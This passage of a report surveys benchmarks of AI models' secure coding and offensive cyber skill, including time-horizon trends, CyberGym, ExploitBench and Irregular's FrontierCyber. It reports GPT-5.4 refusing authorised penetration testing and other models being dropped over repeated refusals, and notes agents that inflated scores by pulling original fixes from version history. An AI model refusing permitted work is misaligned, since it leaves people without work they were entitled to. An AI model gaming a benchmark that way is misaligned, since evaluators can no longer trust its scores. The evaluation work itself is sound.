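| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 59.8% | 19.0% | Hyrax |

The best secure score was 12.5% in the original study and has roughly doubled since, but most working solutions still fail the security tests. Models released since June may do better. Some agents found the original fixes in the projects' version history, which inflated their scores until Endor Labs added a check for this. The check cannot correct for fixes that a model saw in training.

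Security scores also depend on the harness and the set-up. Endor Labs measured 17.3% for GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness in March. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports 28.5% for the same model in the OpenCode harness, on a 186-task version of SusVibes, and a functional score of 93.0%. The paper is about a tool that attacks an agent's draft and returns any failures for repair. The tool improved security in all the reported set-ups.

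A model can get much better at writing working code without getting much better at writing secure code. In one harness, Zhao and colleagues found that replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised the functional score from 21.5% to 53.5%, but the secure score only from 8.5% to 9.0%. The additional tasks the newer model solved may have been harder to solve securely. Agents may also copy insecure practices from the project they are working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that new code can be far less secure when the existing code is insecure, an effect that tests on isolated functions cannot measure.

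Every SusVibes task comes from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, so the benchmark does not show how often agents write vulnerable code in ordinary work. It also does not show that agents are less careful than people, since the human code failed the security tests in every case before it was repaired. Results look less lopsided on the tasks in *SecureVibeBench*, for which Chen, Huang and colleagues reconstructed 105 situations where programmers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the best of the tested combinations of five agents and five models produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. Daniel Vaughan (2026), a blogger, identifies it as SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adds that another 23.0% of its solutions worked but were vulnerable.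 About half of its working code was therefore secure.

### Recognising, writing and attacking

A model may be able to recognise safe code but not write it reliably. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition by showing models two versions of a function, from before and after a security repair, and asking them to choose one. The pairs come from a public database of vulnerabilities, so the researchers can add new ones automatically, without writing tests or relying on a scanner.

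The test covered 14 models and used 500 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code in C or C++ and 500 in Java. The score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the repaired version, so guessing would give about 0.5. When the prompt didn't mention security, scores in C and C++ ranged from 0.480 for Mistral Large 2512 to 0.878 for GLM-5. Asking for the more secure version raised the average by only 0.02 to 0.03, and it lowered the score of Codestral 2508, a model made for coding.

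Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.864 in C and C++ without the hint, the same score a model would get by identifying the repaired version in 73% of the pairs and guessing on the rest. Even 73% may overstate Claude's understanding, because repairs often add a check and a model could do well by choosing the version with more checks. The public repairs may also have been in its training data.

A high TOSSS score does not show that a model will write safe code, although Damie and colleagues plausibly argue that a model that cannot recognise the safer of two functions is unlikely to write safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose well in TOSSS, yet it produced secure features for only 7.8% of the SusVibes tasks in Endor Labs' test. The tasks and languages differ too much for a direct comparison, but TOSSS gives the model a safe version to choose, whereas an agent in SusVibes has to notice and avoid the danger unprompted.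 *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that five models were good at recalling facts and identifying known vulnerabilities but much worse at designing secure systems.

Attacking a running system is another skill, which the secure-coding scores above do not measure. The attacker has to find a flaw in somebody else's program, often without seeing its code, and make an exploit work against it. A model might know how to break into a shop that uses the unsafe bookshop search even if it writes that version itself, or might not know how even if it always writes the safe one.

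## Does skill at coding predict skill at attacking systems?

There are good reasons to expect skill at coding to predict skill at attacking systems. An exploit is code, and finding a vulnerability often means reading someone else's program closely enough to notice how it handles unusual input. Coding agents and attacking agents also both run commands, read the error messages and try again. If these shared skills determined whether an attack succeeded, a developer could estimate a model's ability to attack from its coding scores, and separate security tests would add little.

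Coding skill would have to predict attacking skill closely. Security tests matter most when a new model is unexpectedly good at attacking, and an estimate based on a loose correlation between the two skills would miss that case.

Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare between software development and cybersecurity. A model that solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified and 80% of Cybench hasn't shown equal skill at both, because one set of tasks may be harder. The time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of tasks in both fields by how long they take people.

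### Measuring difficulty in human time

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, developed this method for software tasks.

Evaluators collect tasks of very different lengths and find out how long each one takes a skilled person. The model then attempts them all, and its rate of success usually falls as the human time rises. To describe that fall, evaluators fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

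p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, because when t = h the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half. The slope β sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time t doubles. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same step as going from 5 to 10 hours.

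Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. Its 80% horizon is the value of t for which p(t) is 0.8, and rearranging the formula gives:

log₂(h/t) = ln(0.8/0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 1.98

The task therefore has to be about 46 minutes long, which is 180 minutes divided by 2^1.98, or about 3.95. The model has a 33% chance of success at a six-hour task on the same curve.

A time horizon means little without its success rate, since the same model has a horizon of 3 hours at 50% success and 46 minutes at 80%. The ratio between the two horizons depends on the slope. With a slope of 1.4, a 50% horizon of 3 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 91 minutes.

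The hours in a horizon measure how long a person takes to do a task, and a model may need far less time or far more. They are also only a rough guide to how difficult the task is for a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time but easily complete others that people find hard.

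A model's time horizon also depends on whose completion times the evaluators use. In June 2025, the researcher Sean Peters applied METR's method to five benchmarks of attack tasks. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the best models in that study had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every five months. That was far below METR's horizons for software, but Peters acknowledged in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) that his human times could explain much of the gap, because he had relied on the fastest solvers in hacking competitions. If the fastest solver is four times as quick as an ordinary professional, every horizon will be a quarter as long as it would be using the professional's times.

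An error of this kind doesn't change the doubling time if it shrinks all the horizons by the same factor. Doubling times are therefore safer to compare across the two fields than horizons.

### How fast the horizons are growing

AISI has made this comparison. In its cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. Some tasks involve attacking websites, and others involve reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

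In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% level. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at the 80% level had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

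For software, AISI fitted its own curve to METR's results, again at the 80% level and from late 2024, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is hard to distinguish from the doubling time for cyber, which AISI estimated at between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. But the cyber estimate from three months earlier, in November 2025, compared with the same software figure, would have suggested that models were improving at attack only about half as fast as at software.

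The tasks are also too easy to measure newer models well. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Fitting a logistic curve to find where the chance of success drops requires failures as well as successes. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

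### The Lyptus study

The largest of these studies of attack tasks comes from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of this earlier work, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The study used 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts helped establish how long people take to complete them. *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), lists seven benchmarks that the study drew on, including Cybench. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (both 2026).

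According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds to roughly three hours over those years. It doubled every 9.8 months across the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex (3.1 hours) and Opus 4.6 (3.2 hours) were both above the trend. GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, or one doubling at the recent pace.

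| Tasks | Success rate | Models released | Doubling time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 50% | Up to mid-2025 | About 5 months | Peters |
| Cyber | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | AISI |
| Cyber | 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | 50% | 2019 to 2026 | 9.8 months | Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder |
| Cyber | 50% | 2024 to 2026 | 5.7 months | Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder |
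| Mostly software | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | AISI, from METR's results |

The Lyptus figures are for 50% success, while AISI's software figure is for 80%. The doubling times at the two levels match only if the slope of the curve stays the same from one model to the next. That seems to have been true of AISI's data in November 2025, when the doubling time was 8 months at both levels, but it may not be true of other data.

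The horizons themselves are even harder to compare between studies. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon of 3.1 hours is about 30 times the 6 minutes that Peters found for the best models less than a year earlier, both measured at 50% success. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, horizons would grow only about fourfold in a full year, so most of the jump must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and the test set-up.

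Some of the Lyptus tasks are hardly security tasks. One of the seven benchmarks, NL2Bash, asks a model to turn a plain English instruction into a command for the computer's operating system, which programmers do every day. GPT-2's 30-second horizon can only come from very short tasks like these. The trend since 2019 therefore starts with a skill used as much in coding as in hacking, so some of its resemblance to the software trend comes from the choice of tasks. At the other end of the scale, CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw in real software and asks it to write an input that triggers the flaw.

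### Five times the tokens

Lyptus measured all these horizons with a budget of 2 million tokens. With 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase is nearly 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of progress at the trend since 2024. Testing only with the smaller budget would have underestimated the model by that much.

Retries may explain part of the rise. According to an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus repeated only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model kept its successes and got a second try at its failures, which would have raised its score somewhat even with the old budget.

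The Lyptus researchers took the result as a sign that they were underestimating the pace of progress. This follows only if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. If every model's horizon tripled, the trend line would move up but the doubling time would stay the same. AISI has found that recent models do gain more, which supports the researchers' reading. On AISI's cyber ranges, increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

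In a separate analysis of token budgets, AISI reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A limit of 2 or 2.5 million makes models easier to compare, but a serious attacker would have little reason to keep to it. A coding score and a cyber score may differ only because the tests used different token budgets.

### Why similar trends do not prove transfer

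Similar doubling times for coding and attacking could come from transfer, where getting better at coding makes a model better at attacking, or from a common cause. Newer models are better at following instructions, keeping track of long tasks and recovering from mistakes, which helps with both kinds of work. Developers may also train the same model for both.

Coding and attack scores can rise together across generations of models even when the better coder within each generation is the worse attacker. In an invented example, two older models score 40 and 44 on a coding test and 12 and 8 on an attack test, while two newer ones score 78 and 82 on coding and 35 and 31 on attack. The correlation across all four models is 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But anyone who used the coding scores to decide which new model needed stricter safeguards would choose the wrong one.

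Coding scores can help predict attack scores even if coding skill doesn't transfer to attacking systems. If general ability drives both skills, a large rise in a model's coding score is a good reason to expect a rise in its attack score. The prediction is unreliable when a developer improves one skill more than the other, so a proper test has to compare models of about the same age and general ability.

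AISI's comparison doesn't show whether a model's coding score predicts its security score, because it compares two doubling times rather than each model's two scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at individual models but includes no coding tests. It combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Models can therefore be well ahead of the trend in security, and by different amounts, although the two intervals overlap.

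It is less clear whether Mythos Preview's coding scores would have predicted its skill at attacking systems. AISI found that the model was far above the cyber trend, but including it in the fit to METR's software results only shortened the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This is weak evidence that the model improved more at attack than at software, because adding one model has a limited effect on a fitted line, and AISI gives no matching figure for its cyber tasks. Epoch AI also points out that some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one released in April.

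Researchers could get a firmer answer by training a model on coding tasks alone and testing its attack skills before and after. Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison within software. They found that a small model trained on the SWE-Gym collection was much better than the original at SWE-bench Verified but hardly better at writing tests for reported faults. If practice at repairing code helps so little with a related coding task, its effect on attack skills needs to be measured too. However, results from a small, narrowly trained model may not apply to the largest models, which learn from a far wider mix of tasks.

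### Evidence against transfer

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, makes the most direct claim that coding skill does not carry over to security tasks. It concludes that models that excel at coding and mathematics provide "minimal direct gains on security tasks". SentinelOne sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the view that general models are not enough.

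The review draws on other people's benchmarks of defensive work, such as reading malware reports and searching the logs of a breached network. On CyberSOCEval, models that reason at length before answering did not gain the advantage they have in coding and mathematics. On ExCyTIn-Bench, models with good coding scores had trouble planning a long investigation.

These results are a reason for caution about defensive work, but they don't establish the broader claim. The CyberSOCEval result concerns the benefit of extra reasoning, not skill at coding. Coding skill could also closely predict scores on a hard test even when all the scores are low, as long as the models that code best still score highest. And coding skill could help an attacker much more than an analyst, because building an exploit takes a lot of programming and deciding which alerts matter takes little.

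A model can do well on single attack tasks and still fail at whole operations. The security-testing company Irregular examined GPT-5.3-Codex, the programming model that reached 3.1 hours in the Lyptus study. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes strong results on well-defined problems, such as spotting a badly configured system, and weaknesses in long-term planning, adapting to a scenario and avoiding detection. The model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which run an attack from start to finish, although later models have completed some. Programmers repairing software rarely have to avoid detection, so coding benchmarks don't measure that skill.

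Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, argue that security needs specialized models. They work at SuperIntel, which has developed two such models, and they compared one with six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model read 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 vulnerable and 72 safe, and had to identify the vulnerable ones and name the type of flaw.

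SuperIntel's model caught 66 of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 7 of the safe ones. Codex 5.3, OpenAI's programming model, was the best of the general models, catching 64 and wrongly flagging 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most, 72, but also flagged 31 safe functions, so a company that used it this way would spend much of its time on false alarms.

The specialised model judged 131 functions correctly and Codex judged 125, a small difference that could be due to chance in a test of this size. GPT-5.4 judged only 106 correctly, but Codex could reason before answering and GPT-5.4 could not, so the gap between them doesn't show that training for code helps with finding flaws.

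In the other half of the study, the models had to find flaws in five running web applications without seeing the source code. The team had built these applications, which included a shop and a bank, with 118 known vulnerabilities. The most useful results come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the team tried it with several levels of help:

- With only a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities, it found 17 of the 118, or 14%.
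- With professional tools for testing websites, it found 36, or 31%.
- With the same tools and a step-by-step procedure for each type of flaw, it found 83, or 70%.

The paper's abstract reports lower figures for the first two set-ups (4 to 8% and 10 to 19%) than these counts give.

Dahiya and colleagues read the results as proof that general models lack a method for security work. Supplying one is a form of elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. Here it raised the coding agent's score almost fivefold, from 17 vulnerabilities to 83. An evaluator could not have predicted from a coding score which result to expect. The higher figure may overstate the agent's ability, since the same team wrote both the procedures and the applications. Performance also varied between models given the same procedures. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 of the vulnerabilities and reported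 45 that did not exist.

The study includes no coding scores, so it can't show whether the better programmers were the better attackers. It does show one reason why a model might score well on coding but poorly on attacks. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs because it took the authorised testing for a real attack, and it could not reliably finish the step-by-step procedure. The team also tried to include Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos, but left both out because its requests were repeatedly refused on security grounds. A low attack score can therefore reflect a model's safeguards more than its skill, while the same safeguards would hardly affect its score for repairing Sphinx.

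## How is the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities tested?

Because coding scores leave much unknown, evaluators also test attack skills directly. The simplest tests are multiple-choice exams. The most demanding ones give a model a real phone or database and leave it to find a way in, perhaps one nobody has found before. As the tests get harder, the model gets less help and has to achieve more. Each test has a single target, such as a program, website or device.

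### Exam questions

An exam is cheap to run and shows whether a model knows facts about security. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, collected questions from websites where people prepare for professional certificates. The model saw five solved examples, answered from memory, and scored a point only if it chose every correct option and no wrong one. The researchers compared the results with 80%, a typical pass mark:

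- Cisco's networking exams: the best models passed.
- Fortinet's exam on the general principles of industrial security: many of the best models passed.
- ISA/IEC 62443, a series of formal standards for industrial control systems: only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower.
- Fortinet's exams on setting up its own security products: no model passed, and the best score was 62.4%.

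The paper treats the pass mark as the level of a human expert, although it is only the minimum score for a certificate. The failures may matter less than they seem to, because a technician setting up a Fortinet product can consult the manual, and so could an agent. The study also tested no models after the GPT-5 generation of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Exams on general security knowledge are already close to saturation, which is when the best models solve almost everything. Leading models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on two older question sets, CyberMetric80 and the computer-security part of a general test called MMLU. Keppler and colleagues made their own exams harder by dropping every question that at least two of three small models could answer, which removed about half of the questions.

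A model that passes such an exam may still be unable to find an SQL injection flaw in a running online shop.

### Hacking puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles such as MOTP, the website with the flawed login, require the model to act. Good puzzles are much scarcer than exam questions. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which bundles existing tests, includes more than 10,000 questions from the CyberMetric family but only 35 puzzles from Cybench.

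NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, both from 2024, set the pattern for these tests. NYU CTF Bench has about 200 university-level challenges, and Cybench has 40 from competitions for professionals. Zhang and colleagues built Cybench from competitions held between 2022 and 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions in training. Its challenges cover cryptography, websites, reverse engineering, exploitation and forensics (recovering evidence from files), and a few fit none of these categories.

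Testers run Cybench in different ways, so scores may not be comparable. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used 39 of the puzzles, let the model submit up to three answers and averaged the results of three runs. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used all 40 and counted a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Even under that generous rule, Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, solved only 7. Cybench is therefore still useful for separating weak models from strong ones, even though it is now too easy for the strongest.

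A puzzle is guaranteed to contain a vulnerability that can be exploited. It is also usually small enough for a competition, so it leaves out much of the difficulty of real software.

### Known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (2025) gets closer to real attacks by giving a model a program as it was just before a vulnerability was fixed and asking the model to demonstrate the flaw. It uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, found by a Google service through fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks.

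Most companies report results for Level 1 of the test, in which the model receives a description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair. The model has to write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. It succeeds if the input crashes the old program but not the repaired one. Other levels give the model more information, such as the repair itself, or leave out the description.

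*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that the grading rule, which compares the two versions, does not establish which flaw caused the crash. Suppose the repair makes a program reject damaged image files before it reads them. A damaged file could crash the old version through a different flaw further along in the code, while the repaired version would reject the file before reaching that flaw. The model would then have found a real flaw other than the one in the task.

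OpenAI had a similar problem with SEC-bench Pro, which tests the ability to find flaws in the parts of browsers that run website code. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the public grader could not reliably trace an attack to its cause, so OpenAI added an AI agent that checks whether repairing the intended flaw would stop the attack.

Two smaller benchmarks use flaws in web applications. CVE-Bench takes 40 from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and tests whether an agent can exploit them. BountyBench uses 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards, called bounties, to the people who reported them. According to Stanford AI Lab, BountyBench has three kinds of task. In a detection task, the agent has to find a flaw with little or no information. In the exploit and patch tasks, it receives the original report and has to attack or repair the reported flaw. The evaluator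 records success or failure and a dollar value, which roughly indicates how much the flaw mattered to the company.

In all of these tests except the detection tasks and the hardest level of CyberGym, the model is told which flaw to look for. CyberGym also requires the model only to crash the program, and turning a crash into control of the program often takes much more work.

### How quickly these tests filled up

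| Test | Early result | Later result | Later result reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | No puzzle that took people over 11 minutes (2024) | Every puzzle, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| CVE-Bench | Up to 13% | Retired as saturated (September 2026) | OpenAI |
| CyberGym, Level 1 | 17.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 (June 2025) | 83.1%, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | depthfirst |

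The CyberGym figures come from *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an account of the benchmark by the security company depthfirst, and the 13% for CVE-Bench comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). OpenAI's current assessment does not use NYU CTF Bench. The early results in the table come largely from researchers who were building or studying tests, and the later ones from companies with models or products to sell.

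CyberGym went from hard to nearly solved in ten months. Several companies now claim scores above 90%, but depthfirst warns that the last few points mean little. It attributes some of the remaining failures to descriptions that don't match the repair, or to inputs that trigger a different flaw. A model that scores 95% may therefore be better adapted to the test than one that scores 90%, rather than more skilled. Depthfirst has built a similar test for internal use, which may give it a reason to call CyberGym finished, but the faults it lists are consistent with the gap in the grading rule.

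In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin's agents had passed every one of them within four weeks. But Armadin had given the agents extra training and human expertise, so the result reflects the abilities of a specialised product more than those of publicly available models.

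Memorised answers cannot easily explain all of this progress. The security-testing company Irregular keeps its own collection of short tasks private, and its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that performance on the easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months. On the tasks about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Even a test that is kept private to prevent leaks can therefore become too easy for newer models.

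Even a new test can be nearly solved when a developer first reports results on it. OpenAI added SRE-Bench to its assessment in September 2026. The benchmark consists of 262 compiled programs, made from 19 privately written ones, and the model has to work out how they function without the source code. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a harder follow-up from the CyberGym team, has 920 tasks in which the agent must find a vulnerability, prove that it exists and repair it. The median project has 613,227 lines of code.

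### From a crash to control

A model that can crash a program may still be unable to do anything an attacker would find useful. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* ranks triggering a flaw below running unauthorised code on the target, which it ranks below achieving an attacker's goal, such as stealing data. Lee and Brumley's benchmark, ExploitBench, divides the progress from reaching a flaw to running code into 16 separate achievements.

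All 41 of its vulnerabilities are in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code on websites. V8 is also used in Microsoft Edge and many other programs. It is hard to exploit because its developers have added several layers of protection. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and its fix, but no example of an attack. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a cost limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise models on slow servers.

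The 16 achievements form five levels:

1. The model's input makes V8 run the faulty lines.
2. The input triggers the flaw, so that the faulty version behaves differently from the repaired one.
3. The model can read or change memory inside the sandbox, an area that V8 fences off to contain attacks.
4. It can read or change memory outside the sandbox.
5. It takes control of the program and runs code of its own choosing.

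A program checks each achievement without relying on the model's own account. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program places a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The program repeats this test three times with new numbers and a new memory layout, so an exploit that worked once by luck or contains a fixed answer fails.

The table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, for which each model reached a level in at least one of three attempts.

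| Model | Faulty lines | Flaw triggered | Inside sandbox | Outside sandbox | Own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

GPT-5.5 triggered 27 vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview triggered 37, so a test that stopped at triggering the flaw would have scored them fairly close together. But Mythos Preview managed to run code in 18 cases, and GPT-5.5 in none. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that tests like CyberGym measure how dangerous a model's attacks could be.

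The harness also affected the results. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 did run its own code by exploiting one of the vulnerabilities. When Lee and Brumley added reminders during the run, such as a prompt to submit unfinished work, GPT-5.5 got control inside the sandbox for 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13. The same reminders reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors.

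These results came from researchers outside the companies that made the models, although Anthropic had to give them access to Mythos Preview, which was not public. Less than four months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, without the safeguards that limit the public versions.

OpenAI's percentages are average scores across the 41 vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, OpenAI pools the achievements from five attempts and divides their number by 16, but gives full marks if any attempt runs the model's own code. A model with eight achievements for every vulnerability would score 50% without producing a working exploit. Sol's 78.5% is therefore not the share of vulnerabilities it exploited, and neither OpenAI figure is directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. Astra's 100% does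 mean that it ran its own code at least once for every vulnerability.

### Twenty recent flaws

OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory had helped. In one task, the model failed to build a working exploit from the flaw it had been given, then took control by using a different published vulnerability from memory. The attack worked against an old version of V8, but it showed recall as well as skill.

OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that were disclosed later, between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Sol often hit the 300-turn limit, and it scored 11.5% when OpenAI tested it with fewer limits.

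The two tests differ in more than the age of their flaws, so Astra's fall from 100% to 39% does not show that it had memorised the other 61%. The new score measures how often a model runs its own code and, unlike the original, appears to give no partial credit. It is presumably an average over several attempts, since 39% of 20 is not a whole number, and averaging is stricter than counting the best of five. The new test also includes official releases of Chrome, whereas the original tests V8 outside the full browser. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%.

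The check shows that Astra can exploit some flaws whose published solutions it cannot have learned in training. It did so more than three times as often as Sol, even on the figure more favourable to Sol. It may still have drawn on techniques from older exploits, as human specialists do. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. OpenAI built, ran and scored this test, so the result has less independent support than Lee and Brumley's.

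ExploitGym, another benchmark in OpenAI's assessment, gives the model an input that already triggers a known flaw and asks it to produce a working exploit. To exclude exploits of other flaws, it gives credit only if the model recovers a flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended vulnerability. Astra scored 42.4% on the 869 challenges and Sol scored 30.3%, by OpenAI's own figures. Exploit development as a whole is therefore further from saturation than the 100% on ExploitBench suggests.

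### Searching real systems

All of these exploit tests use flaws that somebody has already found. To see whether Astra could find flaws itself, OpenAI let it search widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. Human experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not allow them to suggest ideas. Astra could direct up to 64 other agents.

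After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the protections in the public release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

These successes are strong evidence that the model can do such work, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. They are less useful for comparing models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that the results of such searches depend on the choice of system, timing, tools and luck. A flaw also can't be reused as a fresh test once it has been disclosed.

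Irregular designed its FrontierCyber benchmark to test models on real systems under repeatable conditions. The targets include phones, routers, databases and common programs for handling images and video, many of them in their current versions. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hint of where to look. It sets the target system, the goal, and the model's starting position, tools and budget. In one challenge, the model controls an ordinary app on a phone and has to obtain a file that the app has no permission to read. A hidden flag or similar evidence proves success.

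Some challenges use older software with a known vulnerability and do not specify the method of attack. Irregular labels these separately because they test exploitation more than discovery, but the overall results for Astra combine them with the other challenges.

When a challenge has no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard it is or whether it has a solution. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty of each challenge and rates it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It considers features such as the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how thoroughly people have already searched it for flaws, how many steps an attack will probably need and how strong the protections are. For a phone, Irregular starts with the score for the most similar piece of software, such as a browser, and adjusts it for the device and the goal.

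A model may also discover something important without reaching the goal, so Irregular places markers in the system that reveal partial progress. For example, a browser on a phone should not be able to learn which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits. Human experts then review what happened, with help from a scoring agent that Irregular has calibrated against their judgements.

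Real systems change, so each set of results is tied to a dated snapshot that records the exact challenges, software versions, goals and scoring rules. Even within a snapshot, Irregular considers that a result from June can't be compared with one from September, because somebody may have published one of the flaws or a new attack method in the meantime, making the same challenge easier.

### Why Hard came out above Medium

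Irregular tested both OpenAI models on the same snapshot. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If the difficulty bands were in the right order, success should fall from each band to the next. But Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Sol's results were almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard, so knowing which of these bands a challenge was in would hardly have helped predict whether Sol could solve it.

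Chance may account for much of the reversal. Irregular's results do not include the number of challenges in each of the three lower bands. If Medium and Hard had 90 each, Astra would have solved about 27 Medium and 35 Hard challenges, and the gap of 9 percentage points would have a standard error of about 7. Such a gap could easily arise even if both bands were equally difficult. The true uncertainty may be larger, because several challenges can involve the same system and exploiting a single flaw might solve more than one.

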